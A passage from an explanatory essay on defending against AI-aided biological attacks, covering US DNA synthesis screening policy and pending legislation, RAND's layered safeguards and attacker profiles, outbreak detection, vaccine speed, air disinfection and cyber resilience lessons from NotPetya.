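The new policy is considerably stricter. Suppliers to federal grantees must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and software itself, whereas the old system largely relied on companies to vouch for themselves. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, a control that is biology's closest equivalent to the lock on a nuclear weapon. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

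The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it applies only to recipients of federal money, not to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The health department's guidance for suppliers in general, on ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page, recommends checking orders and customers but does not require it. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

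Bills to close this gap are before both houses of Congress. One, from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, and would add audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI. The idea has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA. Some of the DNA companies would bear the cost of the law, while the AI companies would not. DNA companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want it, because they compete with firms that save money by not screening. No bill had become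 law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January lapses, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
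|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspection of civilian nuclear material | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory except in France |
| Licences to export listed dual-use goods | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| DNA screening | Mandatory for purchases by federal grantees, fully from October 2027; wider bills pending | Voluntary guidance (2024) | Binding rules proposed (2025) |

Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that an American law could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. That is plausible for suppliers that want American customers, but the law would give other suppliers no reason to change.

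The value of partial coverage depends on what an attacker knows. If four in five suppliers screen orders, an attacker who picks one at random has an 80% chance of meeting a check, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the checks. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore pair a target of more than 80% coverage by 2030 with "strategic ambiguity", meaning nobody should easily be able to tell which companies would let an order through. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers. A drawback of the ambiguity is that customers and the public can't put pressure on careless companies they can't identify.

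AI can also make the screening itself less reliable. Design software can propose proteins whose sequences don't resemble any on the lists but that might work in a similar way. Researchers tested this on computers, found that screening tools did not reliably catch some of the designs, and then worked on a fix. They did not make the proteins, so the test does not show that the designs would have been harmful. Still, somebody has to keep updating the lists and software, whereas the old difficulty of obtaining a sample needed no upkeep.

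### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (October 2026) describes nine layers of defence against biological attacks that use AI. The analysis comes from an August 2026 report by the research institute RAND, with Steph Guerra as lead author. It covers only attacks about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and deals mostly with preventing them.

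According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the nine measures fall into four classes: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, looking for signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. Guerra told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds in AI's biological abilities "have not yet been crossed", but that the threat calls for layers of safeguards that reinforce one another.

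RAND's analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with scientific capabilities close to America's. They found a trade-off between how easily an attacker can be blocked and how easily it can be deterred. A lone attacker with little training may be impossible to deter but can be blocked by a lack of information or materials. A state can usually get both, but it has a population, an economy and a government to lose, so threats can influence it. DNA screening and model filters are therefore most useful against individuals, and retaliation against states.

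The hardest attacker to stop is one with a state's resources and an individual's indifference to the consequences. Aum Shinrikyo came closest to this. Blocking and deterrence don't work well against such a group, so it has to be detected early. RAND's analysts suggest pooling the warning signs that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies each see. An odd question to a model or an odd DNA order may seem insignificant alone, but the two together might be suspicious. Pooling also spreads information about innocent customers to more organisations, and somebody has to investigate the false alarms.

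Deterring a state depends on being able to prove who was responsible for an attack, which was hard even for the 2001 anthrax letters. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in microbial forensics, the techniques for tracing where an organism came from.

Several of RAND's nine measures would be weaker if the United States adopted them alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Recent open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger before starting on the hardest measures will probably finish far too late.

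### Limiting the damage

Preparedness can also deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the related argument that governments can strengthen resilience without extraordinary measures such as restricting which models companies release. It also raises the question of why governments have been reluctant to fund resilience. One likely reason is that voters rarely notice successes such as an epidemic that stayed small.

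*Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) divides defense against biological attacks into delaying, detecting, withstanding and combating them. Detection has the most obvious room for improvement. Doctors usually discover an outbreak when unusual cases arrive, and the Belfer Center calls American detection "too reactive". Laboratories can also test sewage, including sewage from aircraft, for genetic traces of pathogens before many people seek treatment. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier will be about a twenty-fifth of the size.

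During the COVID-19 pandemic, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. An international coalition wants to reduce this to 100 days. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand such defences deserves at least as much attention as the threats. In 2020, the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days, and trials and manufacturing took the rest of the year. AI will help most if it can speed up those later stages. Scharfman and Strahle argue more broadly that physical defences do not improve as fast as computing, while AI's help to attackers might. Some governments have also cut back on vaccine development. In August 2025, the US health department ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type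 Moderna makes.

Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill many kinds of airborne germs without anyone having to identify the pathogen first. In a South African hospital, researchers piped air from tuberculosis wards to two groups of guinea pigs and found that ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling prevented about 80% of infections. Conditions in ordinary buildings are less controlled, and the lamps don't stop diseases that spread by touch or through food. But they also reduce colds and flu, so a school that installs them gets some benefit even if no attack ever comes.

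In computing, resilience mostly means fixing flaws quickly and being able to recover. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a patch for one of the flaws the malware exploited, although the malware could also spread using stolen passwords. A 2021 directive ordered American civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit by set deadlines, but it does not bind private companies. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of digital products have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and from December 2027 they must provide security updates for a product's expected life. Britain requires makers of consumer devices only to state how long they will provide updates.

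None of these rules makes a hospital or a small company install a software patch or keep backups that an attacker can't reach. NotPetya wiped nearly all the copies of the directory that Maersk's network needed. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network.
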